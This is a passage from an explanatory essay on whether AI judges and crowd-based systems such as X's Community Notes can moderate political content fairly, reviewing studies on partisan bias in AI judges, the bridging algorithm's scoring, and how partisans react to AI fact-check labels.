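This isn't necessarily unfair. One of the statements was "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", which could mean almost anything, and knowing who said it helps a reader guess what it means. Knowing the party would help much less in judging whether a claim about 90,000 voters is false. The four models, from OpenAI and Meta, are also obsolete.

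A more recent study offers some evidence that AI judges can read an author's profile without penalising every group they might be expected to. In *From Leniency to Suspicion* (October 2026), AlDahoul and Zaki gave seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same claims, changing only the poster's job. None doubted a claim more when the poster had a lower-status job. All seven did doubt people with two earlier posts rated false, so they were using the profiles. But the experiment varied social class, not party. The paper also cites observational data in which AI assistants rated Republicans' posts as less accurate. That is an unequal outcome, but it could have the same innocent explanation as Twitter's suspensions. A party-swap test on current models would be better evidence than either result.

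Instructions can also make a judge partisan by giving it a role to play. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models take the Political Compass Test while playing characters from a collection of 200,000. For each model, they kept 400 characters with extreme scores, then had the model look for hate speech while playing each one. The roles hardly affected overall accuracy on general hate speech. For the text model Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy was 80.8 per cent without a role and 81.3 per cent with one.

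The differences appeared when the researchers used 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all labelled hateful by human annotators. When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B played left-wing characters, it flagged 65 per cent of the attacks on Democrats and 56 per cent of those on Republicans. When it played right-wing characters, it flagged 49 per cent of the attacks on Democrats and 68 per cent of those on Republicans. The smallest text model didn't favour its characters' own side. Its left-wing characters flagged more posts than its right-wing ones, whichever group was attacked. More capable models may therefore be better at acting as partisan judges, although the study compared too few models to be sure.

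The effect persists in newer models. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in criminal cases, and the ideology assigned to a juror strongly affected the severity of the verdict. No sensible platform would tell its judge to be conservative or liberal, but an instruction to act as, say, a civil rights lawyer might also introduce a political leaning, and an accuracy score wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

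### Calibrating a judge on known answers

Some AI judges score how far a text leans left or right instead of deciding whether to flag it. These judges may put the centre in the wrong place even if they treat both sides of every pair alike. Researchers can check for this by testing them on texts whose leaning is already known. Rozado, for example, had his AI judge label policy recommendations from two models he had tuned to the left and the right, and it classified most of them correctly. A judge should at least pass this test, but passing is little evidence that it scores answers accurately near the centre, where most disputes will be.

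*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) puts models through political role-plays and has three AI judges score the responses from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The judges were Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chosen because in early trials they had been the furthest right, the furthest left and fairly central, respectively. On average, they scored a clearly left-wing control answer +50.1, a clearly right-wing one −62.3 and a balanced one +15.5.

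The three judges came from different companies and were picked for their different politics, yet they all put the balanced answer left of centre by nearly the same amount (their scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 points). They also agreed closely in general, with kappa between 0.84 and 0.91. A developer who had checked only whether they agreed would have thought them well calibrated.

It is less clear that the judges were at fault. There was only one balanced answer, and it may have leaned slightly left. The zero point also depends on how the researchers weighted ten traits, such as egalitarianism and deference to authority. A better calibration would use dozens of answers that both Democrats and Republicans had accepted as balanced. Still, the offset is large enough to matter. The score of +24.8 for Claude, one of the tested models, sounds clearly left-wing but is only about nine points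 from the score these judges gave the balanced answer.

Adding more AI judges won't necessarily help. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models a jury whose members tend to make the same mistakes. If each judge is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three will be right 90 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts, the figure is only 82 per cent. Judges from different developers are still worth comparing, because a disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, though agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

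The test therefore also needs people. The tester can ask equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans whether each post in a sample of the judge's posts is false, then measure how often the judge matches each party's majority. In the study of LGBTQ comments, GPT-4o mini matched more of the Democrats' labels than the Republicans', but Republicans who disagree among themselves are harder for any judge to match. So the tester should also measure how often an ordinary member of each party matches that party's majority, and use that as the baseline for the judge.

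### Judges trained only on facts

Training an AI judge only on true and false statements may not make it politically neutral. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon et al., 2024) tested this with reward models by training three sizes of an open model, Pythia, on each of four datasets. The datasets covered facts from Wikipedia, science, questions designed to elicit false answers, and obvious everyday facts. The trained models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-wing statements got the higher average score, and the lean usually grew with the model's size.

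Fulay and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the lean. The first was that political material had slipped into the training data. They found such material in at most about 2 per cent of any set, and the lean appeared even after they removed it. The second was that the models had learned a quirk of style, for instance if words like "not" were more common in both false statements and right-wing ones. In that case, a very simple model that uses only short word sequences should show the same lean. It did for the set of everyday facts, which AI models had written, but not for the other three sets.

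Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that this lean is to be expected. In his view, honesty and harmlessness, two of the usual aims of training, agree with left-wing principles, partly because an honest model defers to experts. This may well explain part of the lean, which was strong on climate. But the lean was also strong on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Hagendorff's wider case rests on the claim that left-wing government tends to produce better outcomes, which conservatives dispute.

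Alternatively, the lean may have been in the model before the training on facts began. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and friendship. The difference was hard to remove through training. Fulay and colleagues used only Pythia for their truthful models, so training on facts may have brought out associations that Pythia already had. Repeating their experiment with several starting models would help separate these explanations.

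Other evidence is mixed. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found, as Rozado had, that base models lean less than models trained to follow instructions, which seems to count against inheritance. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), extra training changed models' quiz scores, but political training data had no distinct effect compared with other data. That fits the odd result that training on science can shift a model's politics. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) also found a stronger left lean in larger models, using a German party quiz, while *Only a Little to the Left* found that size hardly mattered.

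None of these studies repeats the original experiment, and the largest truthful model in that experiment was tiny by current standards, so its results don't show how far a modern judge would lean. But "we trained it only on facts" is a weak defence against an accusation of bias, and a platform accused of bias would do better to publish a swap test.

### Whether companies can grade themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic relied mainly on their own models to grade their tests of political slant. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objects that a model biased by its training may be unable to detect the bias, much as partisans rarely think they are biased. He adds that even if the model's ratings were accurate, the public would be unlikely to trust them, for the same reason that schools don't let students grade their own exams. He wants companies to use ratings from the public and let outside organisations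 check their methods. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters.

The worry about blind spots is well founded, but using another company's model only partly removes it, as the PoliticsBench judges showed. The gap between AI and human ratings, which Hall also cites, is a problem for any AI judge, including one run by a university or public board. Only the argument about exams is specifically about companies, and it is plausible, though Hall doesn't test it. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok over Perplexity, a more neutral AI service, for fact-checks, so people may already care who runs an AI judge.

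Hall calls the companies' studies serious and grants that automated grading is easy to scale and repeat. Abboud and colleagues provide some evidence that it can also be reliable for comparing models. Their main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and they tested no models from its developer. A second judge, the Chinese model GLM-4.7, gave every model a worse score, by 1.5 to 2.2 points out of 15, but ranked them almost identically (a correlation of 0.93). Hiding the countries' names barely changed Claude's scores. On randomly chosen pairs, Claude's agreement with two human annotators was 0.69, compared with 0.81 between the annotators.

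An AI judge may be good at telling which of two models is more even-handed, or whether an update made one worse, and still be wrong about how biased either is. Human raters are too slow and expensive to recheck a platform's judge after every change of instructions. An outside body could reasonably run the automated tests after each update and use a smaller panel, drawn equally from both parties, to decide what counts as balanced. In the meantime, the company could run its own tests. If it publishes the test items and grading instructions, as Anthropic did, a critic who distrusts its judge can run the same test with another one.

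## Requiring agreement across political sides

A panel drawn equally from both parties still needs a rule for turning its members' answers into one verdict. Under a simple majority, 50 Democrats and one Republican can outvote the other 49 Republicans. A higher threshold doesn't solve this if one side has far more raters. An early version of Twitter's crowd-written fact-checks accepted a note when 84 per cent of its ratings were favourable, and a pool with nine left-leaning raters for every right-leaning one could reach that without any favourable ratings from the right.

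Bridging takes into account who agrees as well as how many people do. Its largest test is Community Notes on X, which began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes, usually with sources, about posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if an algorithm finds enough agreement between people who normally disagree. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the designers says they wanted notes on polarising topics, such as covid, that people with opposing views would find helpful.

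### How the algorithm scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is the general average, or how readily people rate notes as helpful.
- $i_u$ is the rater's leniency.
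- $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness.
- $f_u$ is the rater's viewpoint and $f_n$ is the note's. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

The model infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone, without data on their party, so two people who consistently like the same notes get similar values of $f_u$. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that, in practice, negative values correspond to left-leaning rating patterns and positive values to right-leaning ones.

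To find the best values, the algorithm minimises its prediction errors plus a penalty on large values:

$$\sum (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_u^2 + i_n^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2)$$

The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so when a shared viewpoint could explain why people liked a note, the model tends to attribute their ratings to viewpoint rather than helpfulness. Suppose only left-leaning raters, all with a viewpoint of −1, have seen a note, and they rate it 0.6 higher than the average and their leniency predict. The model can account for the 0.6 with the smallest penalty by crediting 0.1 to helpfulness and 0.5 to viewpoint. The note can get a higher helpfulness score only when people on the right rate it too.

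In the 2022 version, a note's status depended only on its helpfulness score, $i_n$. A note appeared if $i_n$ was at least 0.40, was marked "not helpful" if it was −0.08 or below, and otherwise stayed at "needs more ratings". The algorithm ran twice, and between runs it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66 per cent of the time, along with people who had written poor notes. This removed about half of the raters.

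The 0.40 threshold still applies. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes the current main test, which also requires the note's viewpoint to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds some smaller checks. X recalculates the scores every hour, and a note's status can change for two weeks before it locks. Since November 2025, a second model has also been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

### Two notes and a lopsided pool

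Suppose 80 left-leaning raters ($f_u = -1$) and 20 right-leaning raters ($f_u = +1$) rate two notes. The overall average is 0.2, and all the raters are equally lenient, so $i_u$ is zero. If we ignore the penalties, the model fits each group's approval exactly.

| | Left-leaning raters who like it | Right-leaning raters who like it | Raw average | Viewpoint $f_n$ | Helpfulness $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
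| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 on the right. Note A has the higher raw average, but only note B passes the threshold. Here helpfulness is the midpoint between the two groups' approval, minus the general average, so the scores would be the same with 20 raters on the left and 80 on the right. Weighting the raters could also correct the imbalance in this pool, but it requires knowing their politics.

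The penalties also make the number of ratings matter. According to Laprevotte, a note starts, in effect, with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. With $k$ real ratings, and $\bar{r}$ for their average after subtracting the general average, leniency and viewpoint, the score is roughly

$$i_n = \bar{r} \times \frac{k}{k + 9}$$

Note B, with an $\bar{r}$ of 0.5, would score 0.26 after ten ratings, 0.40 after 36 and 0.46 after 100. Note A could never pass, no matter how many ratings it received in the same proportions.

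Under this formula, a rating of "helpful" can push a note that has only just passed back below the threshold if the model had already predicted that the rater would like it. That makes sense statistically, but it would be hard to explain to the note's author.

### Whether both parties trust the notes

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the method on random samples of the platform's users. In April 2022, people who saw a misleading post with a note that the algorithm had scored highly were 26 per cent less likely to agree with the post than people who saw it alone. The effect did not differ significantly by party. Nearly 80 per cent of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the notes helpful.

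An earlier wave of the survey compared bridging with the 84 per cent rule. Democrats found the notes selected by bridging about three percentage points more helpful than those selected by the 84 per cent rule, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. This is the best evidence that bridging itself, rather than the use of ordinary people, wins over the more sceptical party.

An independent experiment suggests that much of the notes' appeal comes simply from the explanations they give. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, some of them misleading. The misleading posts carried either an expert flag or a community flag, both without explanation, or a real community note that explained the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for the expert flag, 0.57 for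 the community flag and 0.63 for the note. Without an explanation, the community's verdict did no better than the experts'.

Notes didn't close the partisan gap in trust. Biden supporters rated them 0.68 and Trump supporters 0.58, and the notes' advantage over expert flags was larger among Biden supporters. Trump supporters trusted notes least when the note corrected a post that favored their own side. Even so, a platform that now labels posts only "checked by AI" could probably gain some trust among supporters of both parties by adding two sentences of reasons and a link.

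Accepted notes don't calm the discussion either. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the programme's first four years, reports that displaying a note increases anger in the replies by 13 per cent and moral outrage by 16 per cent.

### How many notes appear, and how late

X published 91,670, or about 11 per cent, of the 857,256 notes that users and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. The rate was similar in earlier years. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30 per cent of the notes X displayed up to July 2024 later disappeared. Among languages with more than 1,000 notes, *Community Notes* (2025) found an average publication rate of 10.9 per cent, with Polish lowest at 5.8 per cent. Laprevotte reports that Meta, which adopted X's approach when it ended professional fact-checking in the United States, publishes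 6 per cent of notes.

A large part of the reason notes fail to pass is a shortage of raters, not partisan deadlock. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met every condition of the main test except the helpfulness score. A third of them had ratings good enough to pass and needed only more ratings like those. Many of these notes will never get them, since 44 per cent of the older ones received no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day. The shortage is also getting worse. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), the number of notes rose by 59 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent.

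Notes that do pass are often late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that helpful notes reached that status a median of 6.2 hours after they were written. The average was 21.7 hours because some took far longer. These figures exclude the time between the post going up and somebody writing the note. Laprevotte cites research in which notes became visible after about 80 per cent of a post's engagement had occurred. A note that appears a day later is almost useless against a false claim posted on the eve of an election.

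Laprevotte proposes that X publish a note once its support on both sides is at least as strong, and its opposition at least as weak, as that of five notes X has already published. The proposal also includes some extra safeguards. He tested the rule on past ratings and found that using it alongside X's own would publish 39 per cent more notes. Raters whom X had chosen at random called 86 per cent of these additional notes helpful, compared with 91 per cent of the notes published under X's own rule.

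The proposal would also change who can manipulate the system. One established account could suppress 6 per cent of the notes it targeted, down from 24 per cent under X's rule, but five accounts working together could get 18 per cent of their chosen notes published, up from 4 per cent. A platform therefore has to decide whether suppressed notes or bad notes are the greater risk.

### Which party's posts get the notes

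Bridging has not produced equal outcomes. In the data that Renault and colleagues analysed, Republicans wrote 60 per cent of the posts with proposed notes, but 70 per cent of those on which a note passed. Proposed notes passed 10.4 per cent of the time on Republicans' posts and 6.8 per cent of the time on Democrats' posts. Of the 1,011 notes users proposed on Joe Biden's posts, 13 passed.

The Republican share of posts with notes rose from 60 per cent at proposal to 70 per cent at publication. This is evidence against the suspicion that left-leaning volunteers simply target Republicans, because many such notes should have failed for lack of support on the right, lowering the Republican share. Republicans had written most of the posts with published notes on every topic, from 64 per cent on the economy to 82 per cent on health, so a platform that adopts bridging in the hope of equal numbers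 of notes on each party's posts may well be disappointed.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, though only people can rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the team that runs the programme, reports that the number of notes published each day rose by 86 per cent in about a year. The team's own AI writer, built on Grok, produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of published ones in June 2026, while using only 22 per cent of the volunteers' ratings. It needs fewer ratings partly because it withdraws notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings, which gives the first people to see a note a good deal of power.

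Miller and colleagues don't break these results down by viewpoint, but Li and Bakker report ratings by viewpoint for their own AI writer. Over three months it posted 1,614 notes, labelled as AI-written, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave the AI notes better ratings on average. In a model that allows for differences between notes and raters, the AI notes' advantage was about ten points on a scale of 0 to 100 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but about one point among right-leaning ones.

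The sources cited may partly explain this. Nearly 8 per cent of the AI notes cited Reuters, compared with under 2 per cent of human notes, while human writers were more than four times as likely to cite posts on X. Conservatives who distrust the established press may have discounted notes citing Reuters, although Li and Bakker didn't test this. The AI writer also annoyed people more generally by correcting jokes and opinions. Critical raters marked its notes as unnecessary 37 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for human notes.

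Despite the better ratings, only 13 per cent of the AI notes passed, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51 for human notes). When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher on helpfulness, and pass rates did not differ significantly.

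X's own note writer uses a model to predict which posts will end up with a published note, and it skips many of the others. This saves volunteers' time, but if the political sides rarely agree about a subject, the system will learn that notes on it seldom pass and may stop proposing them. Someone should check whether it is skipping election posts.

### Juries of ordinary people

Unlike Community Notes raters, who work alone and choose what to rate, a jury works on an assigned case and can discuss it. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of 3,000 Americans how legitimate they found various hypothetical bodies that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. According to Glauser's (2026) summary in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*,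 supporters of both parties generally preferred experts to lay people. But they trusted a lay jury as much as experts, or more, if it was large enough, its members had consulted one another and it represented political groups equally.

Small juries are more likely to be politically unbalanced by chance. If a platform drew 12 jurors at random from an evenly divided public, one side would hold at least two-thirds of the seats in 39 per cent of juries. With 120 jurors, this would happen less than once in a thousand draws. A small jury therefore needs fixed numbers from each side, but random selection is enough to make a large jury roughly balanced if both sides are equally willing to serve.

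*The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams wrote more helpful notes than individuals did, and politically mixed teams did better than uniform ones on Republican posts. But the benefit of teamwork shrank when members knew one another's politics. A platform could avoid this problem by telling the public how many jurors came from each side without telling the jurors which side the others were on, although they would probably guess on a heated subject.

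Martel and colleagues measured reactions to descriptions of juries. People who have just lost a case before an actual jury may rate juries less favorably, and a large jury that deliberates can hear only a tiny share of a platform's disputes. Juries seem better suited to appeals, or to agreeing on the examples a platform uses to test its AI judge.

### Asking the public to write the rules

Agreeing on rules in advance might reduce disputed verdicts. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They used Polis, an online tool that, as Wojcik and colleagues describe it, sorts participants into clusters by their votes and promotes statements that win support across clusters. This is bridging applied to rules instead of notes. However, the clusters aren't political parties, and people in every cluster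 can support a principle such as "be impartial" without agreeing on what it requires in a particular case.

OpenAI funded ten experiments of this kind in the same year. In one, run by the Meaning Alignment Institute, 500 Americans worked out which values should guide a chatbot's replies to divisive questions, including one about abortion. About 89 per cent thought the outcome was fair, even if the group had not chosen their own value as the wisest. That is close to the definition of legitimacy, but an overall figure can hide a difference between parties. If the dissatisfied 11 per cent all belonged to a party that made up half the participants, more than a fifth of that party's participants would have objected.

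AI can also mediate. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *Science* in 2024, drafts a statement that members of a small group might all accept, based on their opinions, and revises it after they criticise it. Across experiments in Britain with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and found them less biased. They were discussing public policy, and had no reason to suspect the machine of being biased towards a particular result. Americans might be more suspicious of an AI mediator that was helping them write rules for AI.

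### True verdicts that one side rejects

The main objection to bridging is that it can suppress the truth. Suppose a note explains that 90,000 is the number of voters without a driving licence, not the number who lost the vote. If 90 per cent of right-leaning raters like it but only 20 per cent of left-leaning ones do, its helpfulness, calculated as in the earlier example, would be 0.35, and it would never appear. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* cites research in which accurate notes were less likely to pass on more polarising subjects, such as national elections. Readers would then be least likely to see accurate notes on the subjects where they most need them.

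People can also exploit the rule. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and gained "helpful" status within about three hours. The post's author then asked more than 160,000 subscribers of a Telegram channel to vote the note down, and it lost that status about a day later. Journalists found at least twenty other cases of similar appeals on that channel or another one. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20 per cent of raters, acting together, could suppress the notes they targeted.

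Defenders of bridging can answer that the veto is weaker than it sounds, because the algorithm doesn't require a majority on each side. With enough ratings, the note about the 90,000 in the example would pass if slightly more than 30 per cent of left-leaning raters liked it. With only 100 ratings, it would need about 37 per cent. Real partisans do sometimes accept corrections of their own side. If they didn't, Renault and colleagues would have found almost no published notes about politics, but they found thousands. A good share of the missing notes are also missing because too few people rated them, which a platform can address without giving up the rule.

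Wojcik and colleagues deliberately chose to miss good notes rather than publish bad ones, because bad ones would damage the community and its reputation. The published notes seem to be reliable, at least on one subject where experts could check. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 per cent of notes on covid vaccines entirely accurate. A more accurate fact-checker whom half the country ignores might do less good than these notes do, though nobody has shown this for election posts.

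This defence depends on silence being an acceptable outcome. It usually is for a note added under a post, since the post stays up either way and professional fact-checkers or an AI judge can still comment on it. Martel told Glauser that all three have promise when platforms use them together. A board hearing an appeal, however, must either keep the label or remove it, so it needs a default for when the parties disagree, chosen before it knows whose post is next. If the board needs agreement across parties to keep a label, a determined minority can get the labels removed from every false post on its own side, while if it needs agreement to remove one, the same minority can keep an unfair label on an opponent's post.

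## Finding out whether partisans accept an AI's verdict

A bridging rule can establish that raters from both sides supported a verdict, but not how everyone else will react. Most people who see "checked by AI" under a post didn't take part in the rating and don't know about the rule. Researchers study their reactions with experiments that keep the verdict the same and change only who supposedly made it. The results conflict: in one experiment an AI label made supporters of both parties fairer, in another it worked better than a human label only among progressives, and in a third it made no difference.

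### How a source-label experiment works

The researchers pick some posts and write a verdict on each, for example that the post about the 90,000 voters is misleading. They then randomly assign participants to see the verdicts labelled either "checked by experts" or "checked by AI". Everything else is identical, so apart from chance, a difference in reactions must come from the label. Participants usually say whether they believe the post, whether they trust the verdict and whether the checker seems biased. The researchers then compare the answers by party.

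Two very different outcomes can produce the same headline. In these invented results, Democrats and Republicans rate their trust in the verdict on the identification post from 0 to 10.

| Label | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by experts | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Checked by AI, outcome one | 6 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Checked by AI, outcome two | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

If $D$ and $R$ are the average ratings from Democrats and Republicans, the effect of the AI label on the partisan gap is

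$$(R_{\text{AI}} - D_{\text{AI}}) - (R_{\text{experts}} - D_{\text{experts}})$$

This is −2 in both outcomes, so either could be reported as AI halving partisan bias. But in outcome one the AI label makes Democrats more accepting of the verdict, while in outcome two it only makes Republicans more doubtful.

The experiment also needs verdicts against both parties. If Republicans simply distrust experts, an AI label would raise their trust in a verdict against a Republican's post. A researcher who tested only that post might conclude that AI makes people less defensive about their own side. Testing a matching verdict against a Democrat's post would prevent this mistake, because Republicans' trust would rise there too.

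### Experiments in which an AI label helps

In an experiment published in 2023, Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang had 645 American partisans read a false Facebook post about Democrats or Republicans, followed by a fact-check that cleared that party. A label credited the fact-check to human experts, AI, crowdsourcing, or experts working with AI. According to the University of Florida's *Using Alternative Sources to Decrease Partisan Biases in the Fact-Checking Process*, people found a fact-check less credible when it cleared the opposing party, but the AI and crowdsourcing labels significantly reduced this bias. A summary by the Institute for Public Relations reports that the bias persisted under the expert and joint labels, although people who strongly believed that AI is fair showed much less of it under the joint label.

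Participants still trusted the experts most overall and the crowd least, even though the experts' verdicts were the ones they judged by party. A platform that wants both high trust and a small partisan gap may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

Moon and Kahlor (2025), in *Fact-checking in the age of AI*, similarly found that, on scientific issues, partisan bias had less influence on whether people found a fact-check credible and accepted it when it was labeled as coming from AI rather than a human.

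Chae and Tewksbury, in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, report a more modest benefit from three experiments with 3,978 people. Some participants learned that AI had written the fact-check or had retrieved one written by humans. The fact-checks still helped people tell true claims from false ones, even people who had no favourable view of AI beforehand. Knowing about the AI made Republicans see less political bias "in some cases". That is a weak result for such a large sample, but it suggests that a platform loses little by disclosing that it uses AI.

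In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, the study closest to real use, Hegemann observed how 1,450 Republicans behaved on an imitation of Facebook in September 2025. Each saw 17 posts in which fictional Republicans endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, 12 of them misleading. Most posts carried a randomly chosen label from "fact-checkers", "other users" or "AI". Participants could like, share or comment on the posts.

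Participants engaged with 57.5 per cent of the misleading posts that had no label. The AI label reduced this by 2.3 percentage points, the label from other users by 2.1 and the fact-checkers' label by 1.0, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Hegemann had expected the AI label to do worst. Its 1.3-point advantage over the fact-checkers' label held when she included people who had engaged with nothing and when she weighted the sample to resemble Republicans nationally, but the advantage of other users' label over the fact-checkers' did not.

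These effects are tiny. If Republicans like these saw a misleading post 1,000 times, the AI label would prevent about 23 of 575 reactions. Some of those reactions may have been harmless, since a comment calling the post nonsense counts as engagement. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than the alternatives, but she didn't ask them. Because she recruited no Democrats and tested no Democratic posts, her experiment has the blind spot described above.

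### Experiments in which it helps one side, or nobody

Shan, Wattal and Thatcher ran two experiments with a total of 370 social media users in the United States and Britain, using news from 2020 and 2022 about subjects such as climate change, vaccines, immigration and taxes. They varied whether an AI, a human or nobody had checked a post, and whether it came from a reputable source. The University of Colorado's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* reports that AI checks reduced belief in false news more than human checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about equally to AI and human checks and paid more attention to the source's reputation.

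The headline is harsher than the finding, which is that conservatives responded no better to AI fact-checks than to human ones. They didn't reject the AI checks. Thatcher's explanation is that conservatives trust humans for being familiar and predictable, while progressives perhaps trust the technology. That fits badly with the Republicans in Hegemann's study, who barely responded to human fact-checkers.

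In *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?* (2026), 526 people read posts in which a political influencer attacked a news outlet, followed by a fact-check. Participants' reactions depended strongly on whether they shared the influencer's politics. Crediting the fact-check to AI instead of a human didn't make it more effective, even among people who strongly believed that machines are impartial. Explaining how the checkers had worked did narrow the partisan gap in the fact-check's credibility. Drolsbach and colleagues also found, in their study of Community Notes, that an explanation increased trust more than a change of checker did.

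An explanation can cite evidence that matters more to one side. In *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026) showed 682 people false partisan stories and AI verdicts that cited friendly, hostile or independent sources. The verdicts corrected beliefs better when they used a source from the reader's own side to refute a story that favoured that side. So it might help for an AI judge that flags the identification post to cite a Democratic election official, if the official is right.

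### Chatbots with obvious politics

In most of these experiments, the AI had no political leaning. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo built two fact-checking chatbots that did, both on OpenAI's GPT 5.1. One was instructed to express left-leaning views and could search only left-leaning outlets, while the other was instructed to express right-leaning views and could search only right-leaning outlets. Participants saw examples of the sources each would use, such as MSNBC and *The Guardian* for the left-leaning chatbot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one, and most correctly guessed each chatbot's politics.

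In the first study, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then questioned one chatbot about four of the headlines and the opposite chatbot about the other four, and rated all eight again. When a chatbot correctly called a headline false, trust in the headline fell by an average of 0.78 points. This drop did not detectably depend on how far the person's politics were from the chatbot's. For true headlines that were unwelcome to the reader, a chatbot from the other side raised trust slightly less than one that seemed moderate.

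This is encouraging for an AI judge that one party suspects of bias. But both chatbots had to cite an established fact-checker such as Snopes where possible, and both were usually right. The right-leaning one correctly labelled 80 to 91 per cent of headlines, depending on the study and whether the headline was true, and the left-leaning one 88 to 91 per cent. The chatbots differed much more in tone and sources than in verdicts. Participants also rated each headline twice, with only the chatbot's answer in between, so some may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected them to.

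People also believed the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong. An incorrect verdict on a true headline lowered trust in it by 0.96 points, at least as much as a correct verdict lowered trust in a false headline. High acceptance therefore doesn't prove that an AI overseer is good, and a platform that measures only whether people follow the AI's verdicts will count its mistakes as successes.

*Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) found that warnings from human fact-checkers with open political loyalties still corrected false beliefs and didn't backfire.

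A chatbot's politics mattered much more when people could choose which chatbot to use. In the second study, with 293 other participants, 89 per cent of liberals and three-quarters of moderates picked the left-leaning chatbot, while 64 per cent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. So people may accept a correction from the other side's AI when they are given one, but seldom ask for one.

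### Grok and Perplexity on X

X offers that choice to everyone, because any user can tag Grok or Perplexity under a post and ask whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected all 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6 per cent of people's interactions with the two chatbots. Indicator's *Grok is this true*, which covers an earlier version of the study, reports that "@grok is this true" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after it joined X.

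Users who asked Grok to check posts were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Users from both parties were more likely to request checks on Republicans' posts than on Democrats' posts, and both chatbots were more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate. A Republican who uses Grok to avoid liberal fact-checkers will therefore often get the same verdict those fact-checkers would have given.

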